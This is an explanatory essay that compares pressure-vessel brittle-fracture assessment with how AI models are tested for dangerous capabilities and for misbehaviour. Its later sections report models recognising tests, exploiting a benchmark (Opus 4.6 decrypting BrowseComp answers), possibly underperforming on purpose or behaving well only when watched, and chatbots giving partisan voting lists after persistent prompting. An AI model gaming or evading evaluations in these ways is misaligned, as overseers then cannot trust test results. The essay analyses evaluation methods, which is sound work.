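A newer flange can therefore have a stricter limit than an older one of the same nominal steel. The dates also suggest that some flange steel became less reliable well before the steelmaking changes that Sperko warned about in 2016.

Other changes limit the credit an owner can claim for heat treatment or low pressure. An engineer can no longer count the original post-weld heat treatment if a welder later repaired the part by a method that replaces heat treatment with high preheat or carefully placed weld beads. Such a repair leaves new residual stress that the original treatment could not have relaxed. For impact-tested steel left as welded, the MAT can usually go no lower than −48 °C, however low the pressure, unless the impact tests were at −46 °C or colder. With heat treatment, the limit is −104 °C. Reducing the pressure does not remove residual stress, which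 probably explains much of the difference.

The 2021 edition also requires a Level 3 assessment when a vessel fails the screening for shock chilling, in which a cold fluid suddenly cools the wall. A curve of pressure against temperature cannot cover this properly, because uneven cooling adds its own stress.

The law can lag behind these corrections. In 2021, California's refinery regulations still referred to the 2000 edition, so a refinery could comply by using that edition's brittle-fracture screening. E2G, an engineering consultancy whose president was the standard's technical editor, asked the state to require the latest edition instead. It said the joint committee had found the older screening inadequate for parts such as flanges and the reinforced areas around nozzles.

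*Update on Proposed Modifications to API 579 PART 3 Brittle Fracture Screening* (Macejko, 2023) warns that the screening procedures in the 2021 edition still "could prove unsafe in some instances". In 2016 the committee began a project to rewrite Part 3 and base Levels 1 and 2 on the fracture mechanics already used at Level 3. Macejko works for E2G, which sells such assessments, but the committee's repeated corrections support the warning. *Behind the Bulletin* (Osage, 2025) refers to a planned 2026 edition, and ASME's draft *Schedule of Meetings* (2026) lists a presentation on a new Annex 3B.

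### Embrittlement in refinery reactors

The simpler levels also do not apply to a vessel whose steel may lose toughness in service. Macejko and Dux describe a refinery reactor, built in 1987 with a wall 205 mm thick, that treats oil with high-pressure hydrogen at 360 to 393 °C. Hydrogen embrittles the steel, as it did at Oulu, and years at such temperatures can cause temper embrittlement, which raises the steel's transition temperature. The steel is still tough at the normal operating temperature, so the danger arises mainly during start-up and shutdown.

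The owner wanted faster start-ups. In a Level 3 analysis, E2G used a toughness estimate that only 5% of results should fall below, and adjusted it for both kinds of embrittlement. The calculated limits for sudden fracture were much less restrictive than the existing ones. However, hydrogen could still make a crack grow slowly at some of the newly permitted pressures and temperatures. The owner adopted the new limits anyway and relied on inspection to catch slow growth.

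Part of the improvement may have come from the size of the assumed crack. E2G used a depth of 25 mm, about one eighth of the wall, whereas Macejko and Dux's piping example includes a crack extending through a quarter of the wall. Halving the depth reduces the stress intensity by about 29%. The Welding Research Council's *Recommendations for Establishing the Minimum Pressurization Temperature (MPT) for Equipment* (2017) provides solutions for both depths. The shallower assumption is reasonable only if inspectors can reliably find cracks of that size. The calculation also depends on how accurately E2G estimated the embrittlement, since it reports no toughness tests on steel from the ageing reactor.

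### How neutrons change the limits

Fast neutrons from a reactor's core displace atoms in the wall of the pressure vessel. The damage obstructs dislocations, which makes the steel stronger but raises its transition temperature. A power reactor normally runs at around 300 °C, where even embrittled steel should be tough, so the temperature limits matter during pressure tests, start-up and shutdown.

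NRC's *History of P-T Limits for Heatup, Cooldown, and Leak Test* describes how US regulators developed pressure-temperature limits. Early drafts required a minimum Charpy energy and set a single temperature for applying 25% of the operating pressure. By 1973 the proposed rule used fracture mechanics instead, which allowed the pressure to rise gradually as the metal warmed.

The calculation starts with a reference temperature, RT_NDT, which is the higher of two values. The first is the nil-ductility temperature from the drop-weight test. The second is 60 °F (33 °C) below the temperature at which Charpy bars absorb at least 50 foot-pounds (68 joules) and widen by at least 0.9 mm as they break.

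The toughness curve that ASME adopted in the 1970s is

K_IR = 26.777 + 1.223 exp{0.0145 [T − (RT_NDT − 160)]}

with temperatures in °F and toughness in ksi√in. In metric units this is approximately

K_IR = 29.4 + 13.7 exp[0.026 (T − RT_NDT)] MPa√m

with temperatures in °C. It follows the low end of measurements made under rapid loading and on running cracks. A crack that starts in a small brittle spot, as at Ashland, should therefore stop in the surrounding steel if it is still no larger than the crack assumed in the calculation.

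The rules assume ASME's usual reference crack, which is a quarter of the wall deep for walls 4 to 12 inches (about 100 to 300 mm) thick. The committee that recommended it thought inspectors were unlikely to miss a crack that large. The committee left out residual stress, partly because reactor vessels go through post-weld heat treatment. The Wolverhampton converter also went through that treatment, but its weld never got hot enough. The safety factors provide some protection against such a mistake.

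For normal operation, ASME doubles the stress intensity from pressure and adds the stress intensity from uneven heating. The total must not exceed the toughness. For pressure tests with the reactor shut down, ASME multiplies the stress intensity from pressure by 1.5 instead of 2.

Appendix G also sets minimum temperatures based on the flange that holds the vessel's lid, because the bolts put it under high stress. When the vessel contains fuel and the pressure is above 20% of the original hydrotest pressure, the metal must be at least 90 °F (50 °C) above the flange's reference temperature during a test, and at least 120 °F (67 °C) above it during heating and cooling with the core shut down. The draft rule had set the latter margin at 150 °F (83 °C), but the NRC reduced it after public comments. Once the core sustains a chain reaction, the calculated limits rise by another 40 °F (22 °C).

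### An illustrative reactor vessel

Suppose a reactor vessel has a wall 200 mm thick and a stress of 170 MPa at working pressure. The assumed crack is 50 mm deep, and the small-crack formula gives a stress intensity of about 75 MPa√m. Suppose also that uneven heating adds 10 MPa√m in operation and nothing in a test. When the vessel is new, the wall and the flange both have a reference temperature of −10 °C. Later the reference temperature of the wall beside the core rises to 70 °C, while that of the flange, which receives far fewer neutrons, stays at −10 °C. The table gives the lowest permitted temperatures under the 1970s toughness curve and the flange rules.

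| Condition, with the core shut down | New vessel | Embrittled vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Test at half working pressure | 40 °C, set by the flange | 96 °C |
| Test at working pressure | 59 °C | 139 °C |
| Heating or cooling at half working pressure | 57 °C, set by the flange | 124 °C |
| Heating or cooling at working pressure | 77 °C | 157 °C |

The toughness curve depends only on how far the metal is above its reference temperature. Each degree that embrittlement adds to the reference temperature therefore raises the calculated limit by one degree, though at half pressure the flange rule sets a higher limit at first. ASME later adopted a less restrictive curve for slowly loaded cracks. That curve would lower the limits in the last column to about 104 °C for a test at working pressure and 117 °C for heating or cooling at that pressure, but they would still rise by one degree for each degree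 of embrittlement.

The evidence from the original hydrotest weakens in the same way. Appendix G requires the metal in that test to be at least 60 °F (33 °C) above the vessel's highest reference temperature, which means at least 23 °C in this example. If the test pressure was 1.25 times the working pressure, the 1970s curve and the coverage condition imply that the test covers the new vessel at working pressure down to about 5 °C. After embrittlement, the same test covers working pressure only above about 85 °C, even if no crack has grown and uneven heating is ignored.

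Later pressure tests are poor at finding cracks because they have to be safe for the vessel. At the lowest permitted temperature, the safety factor of 1.5 means that a crack would have to be 2.25 times as deep as the assumed one to break steel at the low end of the curve. Such a crack would go more than halfway through the wall, though the simple formula is unreliable at that depth. Passing a test under these rules would add little assurance against smaller cracks, and most of that assurance comes from inspection and knowledge of the steel. The High Flux Isotope Reactor is an exception, because its operators repeat the hydrotest to show that no crack above a certain size is present.

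### Steel samples inside the reactor

Operators cannot cut test pieces from the wall of a working reactor vessel, so they measure embrittlement on samples of its steel. Before start-up, they put Charpy bars made from the vessel's plates, forgings or welds into capsules between the core and the wall. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated US reactors before the NRC, was considering such a surveillance programme when it drafted its first criteria in the 1960s. Appendix H of the same regulation now governs these programmes.

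The capsules are usually closer to the core than the wall is, so the samples receive their neutron dose sooner. Operators remove a capsule at planned intervals, break the samples at a range of temperatures and measure how far the Charpy curve has shifted since the steel was new. They add this shift, with a margin for uncertainty, to the original reference temperature and recalculate the limits. A sample that has already received the dose expected at the wall in ten years gives operators early warning of embrittlement there.

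This is much better evidence than an old certificate, but it still depends on several inferences. The operator has to estimate how many neutrons have reached the wall and the tip of a crack partway through it. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers were discussing uncertainty about the neutron flux and temperature at the inner surface as early as 1970. The samples also have to represent the most vulnerable weld. If a slow dose affects steel differently from a fast one, samples close to the core may give a misleading forecast. A shift in Charpy energy only indirectly measures the steel's loss of fracture toughness.

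### What prompts a new assessment

Neutron dose in a reactor accumulates predictably, so operators can schedule capsule removals and new limits years ahead, whereas a new assessment at a chemical plant often depends on somebody noticing a change. The reasons Macejko and Dux list for an assessment include repairs, new operating conditions, hydrotests and hazard reviews that find an unexpectedly low temperature. They also recommend assessing vessels whose designers never formally considered brittle fracture, which includes many built before 1987. Esso's exchanger at Longford was such a vessel, but without a hazard study nobody had a reason to calculate its MAT.

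A reactor operator has repeated measurements of how the steel is changing, but the owner of an ordinary vessel may have only a drawing, a steel specification and perhaps a hydrotest record. The owner then has to infer the toughness from the behaviour of similar steel, and the flange failures show how that inference can be wrong when steelmaking changes. Neither method directly measures the largest crack in the vessel, so engineers either assume a crack size and rely on inspectors to find anything larger, or rely on a past hydrotest.

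## AI capability tests run under weaker conditions than deployment

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. The tester gives the model tasks that resemble parts of a harmful project, such as breaking into a practice computer network or correcting a faulty laboratory procedure, and compares its score with a threshold. A model that scores above the threshold needs stronger safeguards. A lower score counts as evidence of safety, because a model that cannot do the task cannot help anyone else do it, even if its safeguards fail.

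Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google accepts the risk of releasing a model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels, on the grounds that such a model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. In 2025, OpenAI likewise determined that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

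A low score on a capability test shows at most that the model cannot do the task with the tools, time and help it had in the test. The result covers later use only if the test was a bounding test, which for a model means that the conditions were at least as favourable to success as any its users can create. Engineers reason in much the same way about cracks after a hydrotest. Giving a model less help in testing than its users will give it is like testing a pressure vessel in warm water and then running it through the winter.

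### Conditions that change the score

Elicitation is a tester's effort to draw out a model's best possible performance. The table lists the main conditions and how each may differ between a test and later use.

| Condition | In a weak test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can only write text | A user connects it to a web browser, a code interpreter or specialist software |
| Computing effort per answer | The test stops the model after a fixed amount of work | A user pays for it to go on much longer |
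| Number of attempts | One, or a handful | A user retries until something works |
| Prompting | One plain wording | A user rephrases, adds examples and persists after a refusal |
| Further training | The model as released | Somebody with a copy of the model trains it on the task, or trains it not to refuse |
| Active safeguards | Refusals and filters lower the score | A user gets round them, or reaches a version without them |
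| Skill of the human user | A non-specialist follows the model's advice | An expert notices its mistakes and corrects them |

Some thresholds already depend on the user's skill. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons covers helping novices make known threats, and the third includes helping experts develop new ones. For new weapons of this kind, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. A trial with undergraduates would provide little evidence of what such a team could do.

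### How much the conditions matter

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how computing effort affects scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. They set the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, well above the usual level. Each model made ten runs at each task and could submit new answers during a run. In half the runs, it was told whether each answer was correct. The team recorded when each run first reached its best answer, so they could work out what the model would have scored under any smaller limit.

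The first four columns below are the team's averages across the six models. The last column is the gain divided by the size of the increase, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain in score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 |
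| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, but the team raised the limit by only a little more than a third. Relative to that increase, the models improved almost as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, a limit hundreds of times higher made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because the team used only 12 of its problems, so each problem is worth about 8 points.

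Two sets of hacking tests come closer to measuring dangerous capabilities. One had 71 puzzles and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and all ten models tested were still improving at the limit. The other was a simulated 32-step attack with a limit of 100 million tokens, and three of the five models were still improving when they reached it. Of the other two, an older model had got stuck, and the newest had levelled off after completing most of the steps. For the models that were still improving, the final score was not their maximum, even though the token limits were generous.

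McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight token limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They say their own method is simple and should count as a lower bound. They used one basic scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, and a better one might have raised the scores further.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which capable models wrote scaffolds, the software around a model, for weaker ones, mostly to help them work out what other people believe or intend. The gains were large and reliable, but they shrank as the weaker model improved and had fewer mistakes left to correct. The stronger models needed a median of only five trial scores to produce a scaffold. A released model can therefore become more capable without being changed, because somebody uses a newer model to write a better scaffold for it.

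Safeguards can hide a model's abilities from testers. Before releasing two models in 2026, Anthropic tested whether they could plan and run a campaign to manipulate public opinion without human help. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards and training in place. With the safeguards removed, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction in practice. A tester who tried only the protected versions would have recorded scores near zero and might have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

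The result of a test with safeguards on is still useful because it describes what most users will get, but it holds only while the safeguards are working. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic found its bioweapon filters had been off during exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company then downgraded a risk verdict it had reached in February. The designers of the Longford heat exchanger similarly assumed that the hot oil would keep flowing.

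*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that multiple-choice tests may misrepresent the risk from models with dangerous knowledge. It also predicts that a scaffold may split a harmful request into fragments that hide its purpose. Its evidence comes from other safety benchmarks. Models that scored higher when questioned directly tended to lose more when a scaffold divided the task, but the correlation was only just significant across 23 combinations of model and benchmark. The loss is also calculated from the direct score, which can produce a correlation by itself. The prediction about dangerous knowledge therefore needs its own test.

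### What repeated attempts can do

The number of attempts is the easiest condition to analyse. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for two success rates.

| Attempts | Success rate of 1% | Success rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
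| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

Suppose a model solves a task on 1% of attempts. A tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes and reporting that the model cannot do the task. A user who makes 1,000 attempts with the same model will almost certainly succeed at least once. The tester's only mistake is treating the result of 50 attempts as the limit of what the model can do.

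If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 6%. But a model with a 6% success rate would solve the task for most users who tried 50 times. To show with the same confidence that a user has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the user will make, all of them failures. For a user who makes 1,000 attempts, that is more than 58,000. Showing only that the user is more likely to fail than succeed still takes more than four times the user's number of attempts. A hydrotest at 1.3 times the working pressure can cover a useful range of colder service, but a capability test with 1.3 times the user's attempts proves very little about rare successes.

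Testers can learn more from each attempt by scoring partial progress, as the 32-step hacking test does. A model that reliably completes 25 steps and then fails is much closer to success than one that stops at the third, but both would score zero if only a complete attack counted.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it usually overstates how much repetition helps. A model with an average success rate of 1% might solve each task in a set once in a hundred tries, or it might always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case repetition adds nothing. McFadyen and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved 42% of questions in a single long run and 61% when the team divided the same number of tokens among ten separate runs. If the models had had an independent 42% chance of solving each question in every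 run, ten runs would have solved over 99%. The shorter runs explain some of the difference, but the models probably could not have solved many of the questions however often they tried.

Models also tend to repeat themselves. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, at least 92% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A determined user can vary the attempts by changing the prompt or switching models, so a tester should not rely on this repetition as a safeguard.

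The user must also recognise the successful attempt. This is easy when breaking into a computer, because the user can see whether they got in, but much harder for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try. Further submissions raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether their answers were correct, and by 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user who cannot tell which answer is right, because the team counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. Repeated attempts therefore matter most in cybersecurity and least where checking an answer is slow or dangerous.

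### The dispute over chatbots' election answers

Test conditions can also make a system look worse than it is in use. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested how well seven chatbots answered voters' questions. The test measured reliability rather than dangerous capability, but people then argued about whether it matched ordinary use. McQue (2026) reported the findings for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

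In October, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one in ten.

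Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through Anthropic's API, which developers use to connect Claude to their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active there. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar.

The objection is plausible. In April, Anthropic had described features of its own site, Claude.ai, that a developer might not have. The site includes standing instructions on political neutrality in every conversation, and when users ask about registration, polling places or election dates, it shows a banner directing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. Claude also needs web search to get information about recent changes, so a test without search would force it to rely on old information. In Anthropic's own tests that spring, two models searched the web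 for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms.

IFPG's comparison is better evidence than Anthropic's suggestion that safeguards may have been missing, because IFPG compared the two interfaces directly. The comparison was internal, so its value depends on how many questions IFPG asked and whether the same version of Claude answered them on both interfaces. Even if it is right about the text of the answers, it could miss some of the protection, since a banner beside a wrong deadline may send the voter to a site with the correct one. Asking the same questions on both interfaces on the same day, with search settings recorded and banners counted separately, would largely settle the matter.

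Companies also build products on the API, and their customers may have none of the protections on Claude.ai. If the error rate was higher through the API, that figure would be wrong for Anthropic's website but relevant to those customers. A report that gives a single error rate for "Claude" omits whether it was measured through the API or on Claude.ai, which was the point in dispute.

In NPR's own test, a reporter posed as three different New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have given them all a perfect score. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters.

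OpenAI said that NPR had set out to provoke a particular response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic found that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. Both points concern how often the problem arises, which is what a regulator worried about the average voter needs to know. NPR had asked whether the problem could arise at all, and a regulator worried about a deliberate influence campaign needs that evidence instead.

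### What the companies and the EU code require

Not every company's safety policy deals with test conditions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Seven covered elicitation and nine covered how often to test, whereas twelve had rules on accountability.

The most specific rule on elicitation is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the summary of the relevant appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers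 and the way the company expects people to use the model. The methods include further training and adjusting computing effort, tools, scaffolding and prompts. Testers must also guard against the model deceiving them during a test.

This is close to the definition of a bounding test, but companies decide under the code what matching a misuser involves. The Future of Life Institute's examples of reported practice include results for five attempts per task in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model succeeded on 1% of attempts, five attempts would include a success only about one time in 20.

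Google's framework is more general. Its testers seek to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" for each threat. They also set alert thresholds below the critical level, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. Google calls this gap a safety buffer and may test more often if progress is fast enough to use it up. It acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than Google puts into assessing it. A new version of a model needs a full assessment if it is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case for safety.

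OpenAI explicitly treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It adds safety margins, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not show otherwise. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is sounder than treating an inconclusive result as a pass. But OpenAI's framework also relies on some tests to help rule out dangerous capabilities. A lower bound cannot do that alone, so the conclusion depends on the size of the margin and on other evidence, such as attempts by human experts.

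Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, in 2023, defined capability levels, specified the protection each required and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide that protection in time. The current policy instead calls for a strong argument that risk is low, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. The company publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months, and separately analyses any new model that is significantly more capable than those already assessed.

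These regular reports could catch changes that the other triggers may miss. Google's and Anthropic's rules for assessing individual models mainly concern a more capable model or version, but a better scaffold, a lower price per token or a missing filter can raise the risk from a model that has not changed. The Amer oil tank was also unchanged when its owner filled it with a waxy oil that let the wall get colder.

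### Is there an equivalent of the MDMT?

A pressure vessel's nameplate lists its minimum design metal temperature, so the operator can tell when the vessel has gone outside the conditions its assessment covered. A similar statement for an AI model might list the largest token budget, the number of attempts, the tools, any further training and the safeguards for which the safety case holds.

Of the requirements in these frameworks, OpenAI's is the closest to an MDMT. The company documents why it considers a risk acceptable and includes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This serves the same purpose as an MDMT, but the conditions need not be numerical or visible to users. Google's safety buffer resembles the 17 °C margin in a hydrotest, but Google measures it in capability and adjusts it by judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*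 (2025) found the same lack of numbers in a framework that tied its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers. The framework scored 75% on this point, with a request to specify what resources the company had assumed, including how much computing power for further training.

AI companies could publish such limits now for the conditions they test, but they cannot yet work out how a result under one set of conditions applies to another. For steel, temperature is the dominant variable for a given vessel and load, and engineers can use the master curve to estimate toughness at temperatures they never tested. They also have ways to allow for residual stress, loading speed and hydrogen.

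McFadyen and colleagues' plots of score against tokens are the nearest thing to a toughness curve for AI. Suppose a model scores 40% on FrontierMath with a million tokens, and a company considers a score of 50% dangerous. If the model improved at the study's average rate, it would reach 50% at about 7 million tokens. But the gains varied between models by about 11 points either way, nearly as much as the average. A model at the upper end would reach 50% at about 3 million tokens, and one at the lower end would hardly improve. The estimate also applies only to FrontierMath. The HealthBench curve is almost flat, and nobody could have predicted it from the FrontierMath curve, or the reverse.

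The curves also change from one generation of models to the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally continued to improve. A margin based on last year's models might therefore be too small for this year's, much as ASME's exemption curves failed for new flanges made by different methods. According to Anthropic's history of its policy (2026), the first version called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. By October 2024, the company had found that its methods could not confidently predict one, and it relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It had also found that some tests omitted basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes a later statement from Anthropic that the science of evaluation is still not developed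 enough to give "dispositive answers".

Steel within the transition range never gets tougher as it cools, so a test at the lowest service temperature covers every warmer one. An AI tester cannot get the same coverage by setting every condition to its maximum, because more help does not always improve a model's performance. *AI4AI at Test-Time* warns that a scaffold can spoil answers a strong model would have got right, and the newest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study sometimes did worse when the team divided their tokens among more attempts. The most severe test for one model may be mild for another, so testers have to search for the combination that works best for each model.

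The worst case is also harder to define for an AI model than for a pressure vessel. Engineers can estimate a vessel's lowest credible temperature from weather records and an analysis of possible upsets, and it seldom changes much from year to year. A user's budget has no such limit, and the same money buys more computing as prices fall. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cap tokens, attempts and tools, just as a plant operator keeps the pressure low until the metal is warm, but it would also have to detect people who spread their attempts over many accounts. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, it can no longer enforce any limit, so its tests have to allow for the best-equipped user who might obtain a copy.

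## AI behaviour tests that the model can tell from real use

A behaviour test, also called a propensity test, measures what an AI model tends to do when it has a choice, whereas a capability test measures what it can do. The tester puts the model in a simulated situation, such as an office job with access to company email, and checks whether it lies, cheats or does things nobody authorised. Anthropic has run such simulations on models from six companies, looking for behaviour such as protecting another model or steering a human coworker against the user's instructions.

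A pass supports a release only if the model would behave the same way in real use. That is doubtful if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this can distort a result. In a behaviour test, a model may behave well because it is being checked, or badly because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. In a capability test, it may underperform on purpose or exploit the test to get a higher score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an example of such exploitation. The benchmark measures how well models find obscure facts on the web, and in some runs Opus 4.6 recognised it and decrypted the answers.

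### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions per transcript. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that the model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's other models.

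These scores depend on the transcripts used. Li and colleagues took their real conversations from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic. They also found that every model judged Claude's conversations to be more like real use than those of other models, and that this could change the ranking.

OpenAI can compare its tests with real ChatGPT traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts from ChatGPT and several kinds of test as real use or tests. One program then searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test, and another searched for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

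| Source of the transcripts | GPT-5.2 calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

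GPT-5.2's answers on the scheming tests correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97, well above any that Li and colleagues measured. The difference is probably due in part to how obvious OpenAI's tests were, since GPT-5.2 relied largely on cues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

GPT-5.2 recognised almost every scheming test when asked, but mentioned a safety test unprompted in only about a quarter of them. In the rest, it may have recognised the test without writing this down, or recognised it only when asked. Li and colleagues therefore treat the rate from direct questions as an upper limit on awareness and the rate of spontaneous remarks as a lower limit. The upper limit assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

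Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for test awareness that doesn't appear in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same approach to 15 models and found that awareness increases with model size.

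Anthropic uses a more elaborate version, in which an AI investigator translates the internal activity into plain language and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes results from Anthropic's latest system card, its report on a new model. The judge found such awareness in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three slightly older models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

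### What 3,000 clean trials prove

As with repeated attempts at a capability test, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the rate of misbehaviour. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model misbehaves in none of n trials, its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 bad conversations in a million after deployment. Lowering that number to one would take three million clean trials.

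The bound holds only if the trials come from the same distribution as the deployed conversations, meaning that each kind of situation turns up about as often in the test as in use. Many test suites don't meet this condition, even without evaluation awareness. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which covers a suite that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The suite contained many variants of just three scenarios. Three thousand clean runs would be strong evidence about those three scenarios, but as a sample of extreme situations in general they count as only three trials, for which the exact formula allows a failure rate of up to 63%.

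Evaluation awareness does more damage. Suppose a model distinguishes tests from real use as well as GPT-5.2 did with the scheming tests, behaves well in every conversation it classifies as a test, and misbehaves in 1% of those it classifies as real. In 3,000 tests, it would mistake an average of 0.3 for real use, so the tests would almost certainly show no misbehaviour. In a million deployed conversations, it would classify about 946,000 as real and misbehave in about 9,500 of them, more than nine times the supposed limit.

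Running more tests makes the error worse. With 300,000 tests, the model would mistake about 30 for real use, and there would still be a 74% chance of finding no bad conversations. In that case, the 3/n upper bound would be 10 bad conversations per million, while the true rate would still be 9,500 per million.

This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. If awareness affected only the 27% of scheming tests in which the model mentioned a safety test, about 2,200 of the 3,000 trials would still count, and the bound would rise only from 0.1% to 0.14%.

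Some testers have declined to rely on a good result. Anthropic withheld the full results of the Haiku 4.5 suite because the model recognised the scenarios so often. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar decision by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model talked about being tested so much that Apollo thought the tests provided little evidence either way.

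How a crack in steel behaves depends on the stress on it, the temperature and the chemicals around it, and these have the same effect in a test as in service. A hydrotest can blunt or extend a crack, but an equal load in service would do the same. An engineer can therefore work out from a few measurements how far a pass applies to other conditions. With an AI model, any detail that lets the model recognise the test could change the result, including details the tester never noticed.

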